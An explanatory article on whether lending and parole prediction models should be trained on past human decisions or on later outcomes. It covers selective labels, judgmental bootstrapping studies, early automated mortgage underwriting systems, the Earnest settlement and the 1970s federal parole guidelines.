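# Training lending and parole systems on past human decisions or on real-world outcomes

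## What a lending or parole model can be trained to predict

Lenders and parole boards both base their decisions partly on guesses about how people will behave later. A statistical model can learn from their records of past cases how to score a new one. Whoever builds the model first has to choose its label, the value it learns to predict for each case. A decision label records what a human decided, such as "approved" or "parole denied", while an outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as "repaid" or "arrested within three years". Models trained on different kinds of label can rate the same applicant differently.

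### How lenders decide

In the United States, a loan officer gathers and checks an applicant's financial documents, then judges whether the applicant needs the loan and can repay it. This process is called underwriting. Most firms also use software that produces a recommendation, which the officer considers along with the documents before making the final decision, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Loan Officers*, a job guide updated in August 2026. For simple consumer loans, the software may do all the underwriting, while some small banks and credit unions don't use it at all. Some employees specialize in this work and are called underwriters, but here the word means anyone who decides whether an application is an acceptable risk.

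Lenders want their loans repaid with interest. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule (CFPB 2013) also generally requires mortgage lenders to consider eight factors, including income or assets, employment and the monthly payment, but it does not prescribe a particular underwriting model. Loan officers have their own interests. Some earn commission, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that extra pay may depend on how many loans they originate or how well those loans perform. An officer whose extra pay depends on the number of loans has a reason to approve marginal cases that an officer rewarded for loan performance does not, and both officers' approvals go into the same records.

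Lenders keep good records of their decisions. CFPB rules require them to keep the application, the written information they used, the notice of their decision and any statement of reasons for refusal. Mortgage lenders must also report their applications to the government, including those that they denied, that the applicant withdrew or that they closed as incomplete (CFPB, *§ 1003.4 Compilation of reportable data*). The reported data include age, credit score, debt-to-income ratio and the result of any automated underwriting system (CFPB, 2015). In June, the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US bank regulators, announced the release of loan-level data for 2025 from the 4,782 institutions that reported (FFIEC, 2026).

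Under the reporting rule, an applicant who is approved but then turns down the loan has a decision label but will never have a repayment outcome. A lender that approves a loan using criteria from Fannie Mae, a large buyer of mortgages, reports the approval as its own, so the label may reflect Fannie Mae's rules rather than the judgment of the lender's underwriter. Repayment is recorded separately from the application, over years, by whichever company collects the payments.

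### How parole boards decide

Parole is supervised release from prison before a sentence ends. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025), a two-part survey for the Prison Policy Initiative, counts 35 US states that leave parole largely to a board's discretion. The group campaigns for more releases, so its judgments of boards are partisan, but its tables come from statutes and official data. The governor has a role in appointing board members in 34 of the 35 states. Boards range from three seats in Alabama to 21 in California, and a panel of two or three members often hears a case. In Alabama, Georgia and Texas, applicants do not attend a hearing, and the board decides from the file.

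At a parole hearing, a California panel asks about the person's social history, mental state, criminal record and attitude toward the crime. The weight of each circumstance "is left to the judgment of the panel", according to the state corrections department's *Information Considered at a Parole Suitability Hearing*. The Pennsylvania Parole Board must also consider recommendations from the sentencing judge, the prosecutor and the prison's warden, along with input from the victim and the victim's family.

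Much of this is used to predict whether the applicant will reoffend. The second part of Wang's *Parole in Perspective* (2025) found that in 24 of the 35 states, the applicant must show a reasonable probability of obeying the law after release, or something close to it. Colorado's statute, which appears in the Prison Policy Initiative's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (2025), makes the risk of reoffense the central consideration. But boards also have other aims. All 35 must weigh the seriousness of the crime, the criminal history or both, and guidelines in six states include whether release would diminish the seriousness of the offense. Montana's board gives that reason in many of its published denials. A board can deny parole for this reason even if it believes the applicant would never reoffend.

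The standard for granting parole also varies by state. In the latest figures Wang collected, Wyoming granted parole in 76% of cases and South Carolina in 4%. States count hearings differently, so the comparison is rough, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A model trained on South Carolina's decisions would be nearly useless for predicting Wyoming's.

Less information is public about parole decisions than about lending decisions. Fifteen of the 35 states publish individual decisions, and only four of those publish any reasons, although a board may send its reasons to the applicant in writing. Most boards consult a risk score at some point, so a model builder has at least one number to use. Hearings are harder to reconstruct. In Maryland, according to an analysis that Wang cites, officials destroy the recording within 30 days unless the applicant appeals. Other agencies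 hold the outcome data. The outcome is recidivism, a return to crime after release, which researchers in practice measure by arrest, conviction or return to prison.

### How bail differs from parole

Much of the best evidence on parole-like decisions comes from bail, which researchers have studied far more. After an arrest, a judge decides how the defendant will wait for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists four options: release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. Risk scores are common here too, and a 2019 estimate cited in the paper puts over 60% of the US population in places that use them.

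Bail defendants are presumed innocent, so a judge should detain only those at the greatest risk of missing court or committing another crime. Parole applicants have already been convicted, and in most states they must show that they are ready for release. The judge's aims are therefore narrower, and the outcome label, which records whether the defendant appeared in court and whether police made a new arrest, comes closer to covering them. Bail outcomes are also known by the end of the trial, whereas a parole study may follow people for years. Bail results that favor outcome labels may slightly overstate how well those labels would work for parole.

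The two decisions otherwise pose the same problem. A defendant in jail cannot skip a court date, so nobody learns whether that defendant would have done so if released. Judges also act on facts that they observe but that are missing from the training data, which are called unobservables. Stanford Engineering's *Which is more fair*, an article on bail research by the computer scientists Jure Leskovec and Hima Lakkaraju, gives the example of a judge who notices whether the defendant's family has come to court.

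### Features, training and thresholds

A model builder starts by turning past cases into a table with one row per case. The columns that describe the case before the decision are its features: income, debts and credit score for a loan, or age, offense and prison conduct for parole. Another column holds the label. Training adjusts the model's internal weights until its estimates match the labels as closely as possible. The finished model takes the features of a new case and returns a number, and a threshold turns that number into an action, such as "lend if the estimate is above 0.8". The textbook chapter *Introduction* points out that "prediction" is a slightly misleading word for this, because what a model predicts need not lie in the future and can be, for example, what an underwriter would say today.

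Three letters are enough to keep the two labels apart:

- X stands for the recorded facts, that is, the features.
- S stands for the human decision: 1 if the lender made the loan or the board granted release, 0 if not.
- Y stands for the later outcome: 1 if it was good (the borrower repaid, the parolee did not return to crime), 0 if it was bad.

The notation follows Rambachan and Roth (2020). *Bias In, Bias Out?* uses police searches as its main example, where S = 1 means that an officer searched a pedestrian and Y = 1 means that the pedestrian was carrying contraband. Y = 1 is therefore a bad outcome in that paper but a good one here.

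A decision model estimates E[S|X], the average of S among cases with the recorded facts X. Since S is always 0 or 1, that average is the share of such cases that the humans approved. Training moves the model's estimate toward this share by reducing the average squared error. If a fraction p of the cases with the same X have the label 1, and the model gives all of them the estimate g, the average squared error is p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g², which is smallest when g equals p.

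An outcome model predicts Y in the same way, but a bank sees repayment only on loans it made. The model therefore usually estimates E[Y|X, S=1], the share of good outcomes among people with facts X whom an underwriter approved. For a new applicant, the bank would rather know E[Y|X], the share among all people with facts X, approved or not. The two can differ a good deal, which is known as the selective labels problem.

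### One hundred loan applications

The following numbers are invented. A lender receives 100 applications. Its underwriters approve 65 and refuse 35. Of the 65 borrowers, 57 repay and 8 default. Nobody knows what the other 35 would have done. (A refusal rate of 35% is high for a mortgage lender. Bhatia (2026), in *Denial Rates on Government-Insured Mortgages Steady in 2025*, reports 22.0% for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration and 16.1% for the veterans' program.)

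The training table for a decision model has 100 rows:

| Rows | Features | Label S |
|---|---|---|
| 65 approved applicants | X | 1 |
| 35 refused applicants | X | 0 |

The training table for an outcome model has 65:

| Rows | Features | Label Y |
|---|---|---|
| 57 borrowers who repaid | X | 1 |
| 8 borrowers who defaulted | X | 0 |

The average label is 0.65 in the first table and 57/65, or about 0.88, in the second. If all 100 applicants had received loans, the repayment rate would have been between 57%, if every refused applicant had defaulted, and 92%, if every one had repaid. Neither average measures that rate. Entering the 35 refused applicants as defaults would complete the table, but with outcomes nobody observed.

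Now add a single feature, a late payment on some other debt in the past year, and let it be the only thing either model knows:

| Recorded fact | Applicants | Approved | Repaid | Approval share | Repayment share among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | 20 | 8 | 7 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| No late payment | 80 | 57 | 50 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

The decision model estimates how likely an underwriter is to approve an applicant with these facts, and a late payment lowers that estimate from 0.71 to 0.40. The outcome model estimates how often applicants with these facts repaid after an underwriter approved them, and a late payment makes almost no difference to that estimate.

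The table has two possible explanations. The underwriters may have been wrong to hold late payments against people, or they may have been right and picked out the eight safe cases using something unrecorded, such as a convincing letter about a hospital bill.

The lender's profit depends on which explanation is true. Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $6,000 on one that is not. Lending is then profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 6/7, or about 0.86. An outcome model with that threshold approves all 20 applicants with a late payment, while a decision model with a threshold of 0.5, which follows the majority of underwriters, refuses all 20. The underwriters approved eight. Approving the other 12 is profitable only if at least 11 of them repay, and the lender has never seen any of them borrow.

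### Why the choice of label matters

A model trained on past lending decisions can learn some of the underwriters' skill at spotting applicants in trouble, but it also learns any tendency to mark down applicants from one neighborhood, and nothing in the training separates the two. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach "automating judgment" and argues that it inherits every limitation of human judgment except inconsistency. The model can also rely on more superficial features than the people it imitates. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an essay-grading model that rewards sophisticated vocabulary and may match teachers' marks fairly well without checking whether the essay makes sense. A model trained on real-world outcomes doesn't depend on the decision-maker's opinion and can pick up patterns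 that experts missed. Wang and colleagues give the example of signs of disease in medical images that doctors cannot see but that later illness confirms. However, an outcome label captures only as much of the goal as someone specified. Police arrest some people who committed no crime and never catch others who did, so arrest is an imperfect measure of offending, and the error can be larger for one group than another (label bias). An arrest label also omits the seriousness of the original crime, which every parole board in Wang and colleagues' survey may have to weigh.

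## Training a lending model on underwriters' decisions

A lender that wants to train a decision model already has the labels in its files. It collects past files and their decisions, fits a model, measures how often the model agrees with the underwriters, and studies the cases where the two disagree.

### From past files to an agreement rate

The features should contain only what the underwriter could see at the time. The builder also needs to know which guidelines applied to each decision, since a policy change during the period mixes two standards in the data. The builder needs to know, too, whether a program had already recommended an answer. If the underwriter simply accepted it, the label mostly reflects the program's output, even though it looks like human judgment.

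The builder fits the model on some of the files and tests it on the rest. The agreement rate is the share of test files on which the model gives the same answer as the underwriter, and it is easy to misread. In the earlier example of 100 invented applications, the underwriters approved 8 of the 20 applicants with a late payment and 57 of the 80 without one. A decision model that uses only late payments approves the 80 and refuses the 20, so it matches the underwriters in 57 + 12 = 69 cases, compared with 65 for a rule that approves everybody.

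No model with only that one fact can score above 69 on these files, because the underwriters made different decisions about applicants who look identical in the table. If those differences were pure chance, two underwriters who judged the same application separately would agree about 58% of the time. The model would then agree with the underwriters more often than they agree with one another, because it always predicts the majority decision.

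A model's rate of agreement with underwriters should be reported alongside the rate that a trivial rule, such as always predicting the most common decision, would achieve and the rate at which two underwriters agree on the same file. Someone then has to read the files on which the model and the underwriter disagree. Some of these disagreements will be the underwriter's mistakes, and others will depend on a fact, such as a letter about a hospital bill, that was missing from the model's data.

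### The expert's policy without the errors

Psychologists worked out decades ago why a copy of an expert might be better than the expert. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes the method, judgmental bootstrapping, as fitting a linear model to an expert's judgments and then using the model in the expert's place. (Dawes traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later US vice president, who in 1923 suggested analyzing corn judges this way.) A linear model multiplies each recorded fact by a weight and adds up the results. The argument for it starts from a simple formula:

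judgment = consistent policy + random error

An expert's policy is the part of their judgment that responds to the same facts in the same way every time. The error is the part that varies when they judge the same case again. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) attributes this error to boredom, fatigue, illness and other distractions. Because the error has nothing to do with the applicant, it can only make the judgment less accurate.

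Suppose an underwriter scores applicants out of 100, starting at 60 and subtracting 15 for a late payment and 10 for an address in a certain neighborhood. The score also varies by up to 8 points in either direction depending on the day. Over several hundred files, this variation averages out to roughly zero, and a regression recovers both deductions. The fitted model applies them without the daily variation, so it always gives the same file the same score.

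The model also takes 10 points off every applicant from that neighborhood, because it learns whatever the underwriter did consistently, including acting on a prejudice. It will always reject borderline applicants from there, whom the underwriter might have approved on a good day.

Training on many underwriters' decisions reduces the effect of one person's quirks, since a single harsh underwriter contributes only a share of the files, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs that they all hold. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if the judges share a misconception about some piece of information, the model that imitates them will weigh it wrongly too.

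### What the founding studies found

Goldberg tested the idea on judgments collected by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, using the same 11 scores, and compared both the psychologist's ratings and the model's with the patients' actual diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic.

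| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they copied. Even when Goldberg fitted the models on only about 86 patients and compared them with the psychologists on the remaining 775, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. But a model of the group's average judgment was no more accurate than the average itself, presumably because averaging 29 opinions had already removed most of the random error.

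Goldberg also gives the exact conditions under which a model beats its expert, building on an earlier result called the lens model equation. It needs four numbers:

- F is how well the recorded facts predict the expert's judgments (0.77 in the study).
- T is how well the same facts predict the truth (0.46).
- G is how closely the scores from the model of the expert match the scores from the best linear model of the truth (0.68).
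- C is the expert's leftover insight, meaning how far the part of the judgment that the linear model misses goes along with the part of the truth that the facts miss (0.08).

The accuracy of each is then:

model = G × T

expert = G × T × F + C × √(1 − T²) × √(1 − F²)

With Goldberg's averages, the model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The expert keeps only 77% of that, 0.24, because of inconsistency, and gets back a little under 0.05 through leftover insight. The total is close to the observed 0.28. (The inputs are averages over 29 people, so the match isn't exact.)

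The last term matters more in lending than in the clinic. Goldberg's psychologists and their models had the same 11 numbers, so C could only reflect clever combinations of them. In lending, C also includes what the underwriter learns from information the model doesn't have, such as a letter or a call to an employer. When a lending model discards the "random error" in underwriters' decisions, it may also discard some of their best reasons.

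Dawes (1971) doubted that such extra knowledge is worth much. *A case study of graduate admissions* looked at how a university psychology department chose its doctoral students. The committee's ratings predicted later success less well than two of the conventional measures did on their own, and Dawes concluded that the committee's attempts to weigh other qualities made its judgment worse. A model of the committee's ratings also predicted later success better than the committee did.

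The figures appear in the 1979 article. Faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967. Predictions from a regression on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.38 with those ratings, while the admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19. The second figure is weak evidence because the committee had changed its rating scale, which left only 23 students for the comparison. With so few students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The comparison also has a selective labels problem, because the faculty rated only students whom the committee had admitted, so it doesn't measure any skill the committee had at screening out the rest.

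Using the same data, Dawes also gave the three measures equal weight, ignoring both the experts' judgments and the outcomes. The correlation was 0.48, higher than for any of the alternatives. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) found that even random weights beat human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. Much of the advantage of bootstrapping may therefore come from adding up relevant facts the same way each time, and little from the expert's particular weights. So a model may outperform the underwriter it copied without capturing what that underwriter knows.

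In the early test closest to lending, whether loan officers or models of their judgments were more accurate depended on how the data were prepared. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, which Dawes describes, 43 loan officers looked at five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which 30 would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models 72%, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own models. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers.

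The expert's judgment is still not the best label when the outcome is available. In Goldberg's data, a model trained to copy a psychologist's judgments was 0.03 more accurate than the psychologist, and a model trained on the patients' actual diagnoses gained another 0.15. Goldberg proposed copying experts, which he called bootstrapping, only for when no usable outcome data exist.

### The first mortgage systems

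Mortgage insurers were early users of the method. They pay the lender part of its loss when a borrower with a small down payment defaults, and their own underwriters judge each application. Collins, Ghosh and Scofield (1988) trained a system of several neural networks on such underwriters' past judgments. A neural network can learn combinations of facts that a linear model misses. Reilly's *Adaptive Pattern Recognition Using a Multi Neural Network Learning System* describes the general design, which the company Nestor also used to read characters and inspect industrial parts. A controller combines the networks' answers, and during training it directs each network toward the decisions it is best suited to make.

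The mortgage system reached what Collins and colleagues call a high degree of agreement with the underwriters on files it had not seen before. The underwriters often disagreed with one another and applied their own guidelines inconsistently. When the system and an underwriter differed, the system's answer was more consistent with the guidelines.

Bootstrapping theory predicts this result. If most underwriters follow the guidelines most of the time, a model that learns their common policy without their lapses will follow the guidelines more closely than any one underwriter. That doesn't mean the model was right, because underwriters depart from guidelines sometimes by mistake and sometimes through the judgment they were hired for. Only the later performance of the loans could show which departures were mistakes.

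Nestor promoted its mortgage network as "much more consistent in its classifications" than human underwriters, according to a 1988 Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times, *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning*. Lenders could already use loan outcomes as the label instead of underwriters' decisions. The Christian Science Monitor (1988) described a rival kind of loan program that learned from which past loans had defaulted.

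Countrywide, then a large US mortgage bank, used written rules instead. Its system, CLUES, went into operation in February 1993, and two years later it was processing more than 8,500 loans a month for over 300 branches, according to Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner (1995), in *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System*. Countrywide planned to expand the portfolio of loans it serviced from $17 billion in mid-1991 to $80 billion by 1996. Expert systems would let it process more applications without hiring more operators, according to American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*.

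CLUES belongs to a tradition in which engineers interview experts and turn their answers into rules. Experts can report only the rules they are aware of, so interviews miss much of the tacit skill that comes with experience. Interviews also miss habits that experts would rather not mention, such as marking down applications from a particular neighborhood. A model trained on the experts' actual decisions would learn those habits.

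CLUES could approve a loan or refer it to a human underwriter, but it could not refuse one. This is a simple safeguard for any decision model. If the system has learned an unfair standard, the applicants it scores low get a slower answer from a person rather than an automatic refusal, and the lender will eventually find out whether the loans the system approved alone are repaid.

### GENIUS and the 98% agreement rate

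The best-documented system of the period is GENIUS, which GE's mortgage insurance business put into nationwide use in June 1993. The company considered a statistical score trained on repayment but rejected it. Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe (1995), in *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System*, give three objections to scoring. A score does not deal well with the mitigating circumstances that are common in home purchases. It gives only a number, and customers wanted reasons. It also relies on past data, so it is hard to adjust for an expected change in the economy.

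The last objection is the strongest, and it still holds for a model that learns only from old loans. But old decisions also become outdated. GENIUS avoided this problem because an expert wrote its examples for the purpose, rather than taking them from the archive. The first objection is about missing features, and a model trained on decisions will handle a mitigating circumstance no better than a score would if it isn't given that information.

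The builders first broke the underwriting decision into a hierarchy of smaller questions. The inputs to the question about the applicant's assets included the borrower's equity, the source of the funds and the number of months of payments held in reserve. For each question, the expert filled in a spreadsheet with sample combinations of facts and an opinion on each, such as "good" or "poor". The samples usually covered 5–10% of the possible combinations. A learning algorithm then calculated how much weight to give each fact. The opinion on assets became an input to a broader question about the applicant, and so on up the hierarchy, which ended in one of four recommendations: approve, minor review, in-depth review or decline.

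The spreadsheet computed a result for every example, and the expert reviewed each one that differed from her own opinion. The team then tested the algorithm on examples it had held back, showed the results to a committee of risk managers, and ran the full system on real past applications. In the process, the team found inconsistent examples and conflicts with company policy, which are hard to spot in an archive of past decisions.

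In the first month of operation, underwriters approved 98% of the loans that GENIUS recommended for approval. Overall agreement was 90% and stayed there for two years, while the system handled about 800,000 applications. An underwriter had typically spent 15 to 45 minutes on a file, and the company estimated a 20% gain in productivity.

These figures are impressive for 1993, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The 98% covers only the loans that GENIUS recommended approving, which were probably the easy ones. The overall figure is hard to interpret without the underwriters' approval rate, which the paper does not report. The paper also does not make clear how the company counted a recommendation of "minor review" when the underwriter's final answer was yes or no.

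The underwriters were also not an independent check on the program. They saw its recommendation on the first screen when they opened a file, and auditors used the agreement rate to identify underwriters who needed more training. Over time, the rate therefore partly measured how closely the staff followed the program. The underwriters went from skepticism to what Golibersuch and colleagues call "heavy reliance", but the rate did not rise, which suggests that the recommendations had only a modest effect on their decisions. A better test would hide the recommendation until the underwriter had decided.

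More importantly, agreement with the underwriters doesn't show whether they were right. At GE, loans that underwriters approved against GENIUS's recommendation fell behind on payments nearly four times as often as loans GENIUS had recommended approving. The underwriters presumably approved the most promising of the loans it recommended declining, so the difference across all of those loans may have been larger. GENIUS was useful on the overruled loans because it disagreed with the underwriters, since a model that always agreed with them would have approved these loans too.

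By 1995, GE was developing a statistical score to supplement the expert judgment in GENIUS, because customers also needed an estimate of the probability of default. The rest of the industry was also moving toward statistical methods. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan associate the automated systems of the 1990s, of which Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's became the most important, with a shift to standardized, statistically driven rules that now cover most US mortgage applications.

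### The Earnest settlement

Copying past decisions can also create legal trouble. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle an investigation by Massachusetts. The state Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denies and no court has ruled on. Two of them concern where a model's standards came from, and they describe different practices.

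According to the state, Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard. Staff chose both its variables and their weights, on the hypothesis that they would predict default. The state called these choices arbitrary and alleged that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables predicted anything. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The state alleged that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. By this account, the scorecard reflected its designers' beliefs about borrowers and was not trained to predict past decisions.

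The state also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, "in part or in whole" to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. That is training on a decision label, or something very close to it. The earlier decisions came from both the scorecard and underwriters, who could override it on approval and price until 2018. According to the state, the underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them, and they did not routinely record why they made exceptions. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get better terms than the score supported, and some applicants with similar finances got different decisions.

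The bootstrapping formula helps to sort out what such a model would learn. Different answers for similar people, if they were random, are error, and a fitted model would mostly drop them. A steady preference for top law firms is policy and would survive. So would the scorecard's treatment of colleges. In the second model, a guess that nobody had tested would come back as a pattern in the data, and it would look like evidence. (Rambachan and Roth have worked out formally when a past decision-maker's bias carries over into a model in this way.)

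The settlement bars Earnest from using the college default rate or a ranking of colleges as inputs and requires annual tests under fair-lending law, but it does not forbid training on past decisions. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, and it must now make sure that none of its models replicates that rule. Deleting the rule from the software would not be enough, because a model trained with the old refusals as labels could learn it again.

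The record-keeping terms may be the most useful part for a model builder. For each applicant, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used that prediction and whether it approved the loan. For loans that went ahead, it must also keep the history of late payments and default. These records contain both possible training labels, the approval decision and the repayment outcome, so anyone with access to them can check whether the loans on which people and the model disagreed were repaid on time.

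### Language models as underwriters

Instead of training its own model, a lender can now give the application to a general-purpose language model. The model learned what a sound borrower looks like mostly from text that people wrote, so its standards are closer to those learned from underwriters' decisions than to those learned from repayment, although they don't belong to any particular lender. The lender can still measure how often the model agrees with its underwriters' past decisions, and it can check whether changing only the name or neighborhood on a file changes the answer. It should also submit some files several times unchanged, because a language model that samples its answers may approve an application on one run and refuse it on the next. The lender would then lose the consistency that made copying an expert worthwhile.

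## Training a parole model on parole boards' decisions

The US Board of Parole, which decided when federal prisoners could leave on parole, turned its past decisions into a table. It began testing the table in the Northeast in October 1972 and extended it to all federal parole decisions at the end of 1973. The months in prison listed in each cell come from the board's earlier decisions, while the score that selects the column comes from what happened to people after release.

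Many federal prisoners had a short minimum sentence or none, so the board mostly decided when to release them. The label for each decision is therefore a number of months rather than a yes or no.

### Building the table from past decisions

Critics at the time accused the board of secrecy, arbitrariness and failing to explain its refusals, according to *The Utilization of Experience in Parole Decision-Making*, a summary by Gottfredson, Wilkins and colleagues of a three-year research project with the board. Early in the project, the researchers asked federal and state board representatives to rate 101 factors that might matter in a parole decision. The federal group ranked a statistical prediction of parole violation 68th. In practice, the researchers could work out the expected decision from members' own ratings of just four factors: the offense, the risk, the prisoner's discipline and the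 prisoner's participation in programs.

The researchers suggested that the board rank offenses by severity and then decide how long offenders in each group should serve. The board did not feel ready and asked instead for a table that reflected its decisions over the previous two years. The research staff made one using a form of judgmental bootstrapping that produces a table instead of a linear formula. They calculated the median time served for each type of offense and grouped offenses with similar medians into six levels of severity. They then found the median for each combination of severity and risk, smoothed out irregular figures by eye, and widened each median into a range.

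The adult version in use in 1975 appears in Hoffman (1975), in *Federal Parole Guidelines*. The figures are total months in custody, including time in jail, for prisoners who behaved well:

| Severity of offense, with an example | Very good risk (score 9–11) | Good (6–8) | Fair (4–5) | Poor (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (minor theft) | 6–10 | 8–12 | 10–14 | 12–16 |
| Low moderate (forgery under $1,000) | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–25 |
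| Moderate (theft of one car) | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 | 24–30 |
| High (organized car theft) | 16–20 | 20–26 | 26–32 | 32–38 |
| Very high (robbery) | 26–36 | 36–45 | 45–55 | 55–65 |

A sixth level, for crimes such as kidnapping, has no ranges because the board saw too few cases and they varied too much.

In the table, a robber with the best prognosis would normally serve 26 to 36 months and a car thief with the worst prognosis 24 to 30, although the robber was much more likely to stay out of trouble. A board that cared only about recidivism would have released the robber first. The board added months to punish a serious crime, a goal that a recidivism label does not measure (an omitted payoff).

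The decisions behind the table were not very consistent. Gottfredson (1979), in *Parole Board Decision Making*, studied 2,833 adults released from the federal system between 1970 and 1972. Details of the offense and the prior record explained about 40% of the variation in judges' sentences and slightly less of the variation in time served. Time served correlated at 0.85 with the judge's sentence, partly because the law tied most prisoners' parole eligibility to it. The board had mostly been scaling sentences down. Taking medians removed much of the difference between harsh and lenient judges, but it kept the typical judge's view of how long a sentence each crime deserved. Some of the unexplained variation may have come from relevant facts missing from the data, and taking medians discarded their effect too.

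### The Salient Factor Score

The columns depend on the Salient Factor Score, a prediction of how the prisoner would do after release. A nine-item version replaced the original eleven-item one in November 1973. Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, describe how the board's researchers developed the later version from the records of 2,483 people released in 1970, using 902 cases to construct the score and the other 1,581 to test it.

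The sample included people who left prison on parole, on mandatory release or at the end of their sentence, so it has outcomes even for people who never got parole. This removes much of the selective labels problem, but not all of it, since someone who leaves later is older and might have behaved differently if released earlier. A favorable outcome meant that, for two years, the person received no new sentence of 60 days or more, did not return to prison for breaking parole rules, and had no outstanding warrant for absconding.

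The researchers compared 66 variables with the outcome and kept nine. They dropped some that predicted well but seemed unethical to use, such as arrests that had not led to a conviction. Examiners add up the points, as in Ernest Burgess's Illinois parole tables of 1928. Earlier research had found that adding points worked about as well on new cases as regression did, and examiners were less likely to make mistakes with it.

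| Item | Points | Favorable outcomes among the 902, from most points to fewest |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions: none, one or two, three or more | 2, 1, 0 | 88.5%, 72.5%, 60.1% |
| Prior incarcerations: none, one or two, three or more | 2, 1, 0 | 80.9%, 66.4%, 56.6% |
| First committed to an institution at 18 or older | 1 or 0 | 71.0%, 56.6% |
| Current offense did not involve auto theft | 1 or 0 | 72.9%, 52.6% |
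| Never had parole revoked | 1 or 0 | 73.4%, 52.3% |
| No history of using opiates or barbiturates | 1 or 0 | 70.0%, 54.4% |
| Finished high school or an equivalent | 1 or 0 | 72.8%, 64.2% |
| At least six months' work or school in the last two years | 1 or 0 | 72.2%, 60.9% |
| Plans to live with spouse or children | 1 or 0 | 82.5%, 62.9% |

The board later adjusted a few definitions. By late 1975, for example, a prisoner lost the drug point only for dependence on heroin or other opiates.

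The total runs from 0 to 11, and the board grouped it into four bands:

| Band | Favorable outcomes, 902 construction cases | Favorable outcomes, 1,581 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Very good (9–11) | 93.0% | 91.2% |
| Good (6–8) | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| Fair (4–5) | 60.8% | 68.4% |
| Poor (0–3) | 49.8% | 55.4% |

The bands kept their order in the test sample, although the gap between top and bottom narrowed. The score is useful for ranking people, but it adds almost nothing to a yes-or-no forecast. More than half of the "poor" group in the test sample succeeded, so the best guess for every band is success, just as it would be without the score.

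### One case, and how often the board departed from the table

Hoffman gives the example of a man who committed a $10,000 forgery and had spent 12 months in custody. The offense was of moderate severity, and his score was six. A prisoner could reach six with one prior conviction and one prior incarceration (a point each), plus the points for age at first commitment, auto theft, parole and drugs, but none for school, work or family. For that severity and score, the table gives 16 to 20 months. The board saw no reason to depart from that range and scheduled a review in six months, which would bring his time in custody to 18 months. Most such reviews ended in parole.

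The man received a written explanation with his severity rating, the item-by-item score and the range. If the board had miscounted his convictions, he could see the error and how it had affected his score and range.

Examiners could go outside the range, or override the score, if they gave written reasons. They held one car thief longer than the 26 to 32 months in the table because he had belonged to a large criminal conspiracy and had recently broken prison rules twice. In the first half of 1975, 16.2% of decisions at 5,993 initial hearings fell outside the guidelines, with slightly more below the range than above it. The figure understates how often examiners departed from the guidelines when they had a choice, because Hoffman counted a decision as inside the guidelines whenever the legal limits of the sentence determined it.

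The other 83.8% doesn't test how well the model agrees with examiners, because the examiners had the table in front of them, just as GE's underwriters saw GENIUS's recommendation before deciding. In the first four months of the pilot, only 63% of recommendations at initial hearings had fallen within the ranges. The counting rules may have differed, but part of the rise probably came from examiners getting used to the table.

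That makes the table harder to update. The plan was to recalculate the medians every six months and move a range if its median had shifted significantly. But by then the examiners were choosing most release dates from the old range, so the new data would tend to confirm it. If a board retrains a model on decisions the model has influenced, it can preserve an old policy long after anyone would have chosen it. The written reasons for departures are more informative, because they show where examiners thought the table was wrong.

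### Consistency first, arguments about the weights later

Maurice Sigler, the board's chairman, defended the table in a speech in January 1973. He argued that parole boards could list the factors they considered but did not know how much weight they gave each one. Measuring how long different offenders served would reveal those weights, he said. The board could then apply them evenly, and people who thought they were wrong would have something specific to dispute.

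Leslie Wilkins, a criminologist who co-directed the research, put this in terms of fairness and justice. Wilkins used "fairness" to mean treating similar people in similar situations alike, and "justice" to mean that each decision meets an outside standard, such as the truth or the law. If every decision meets the standard, similar people will also get similar decisions, so justice implies fairness. But a board can be fair in this sense and still be unjust, for example if it keeps every forger in prison for two years too long.

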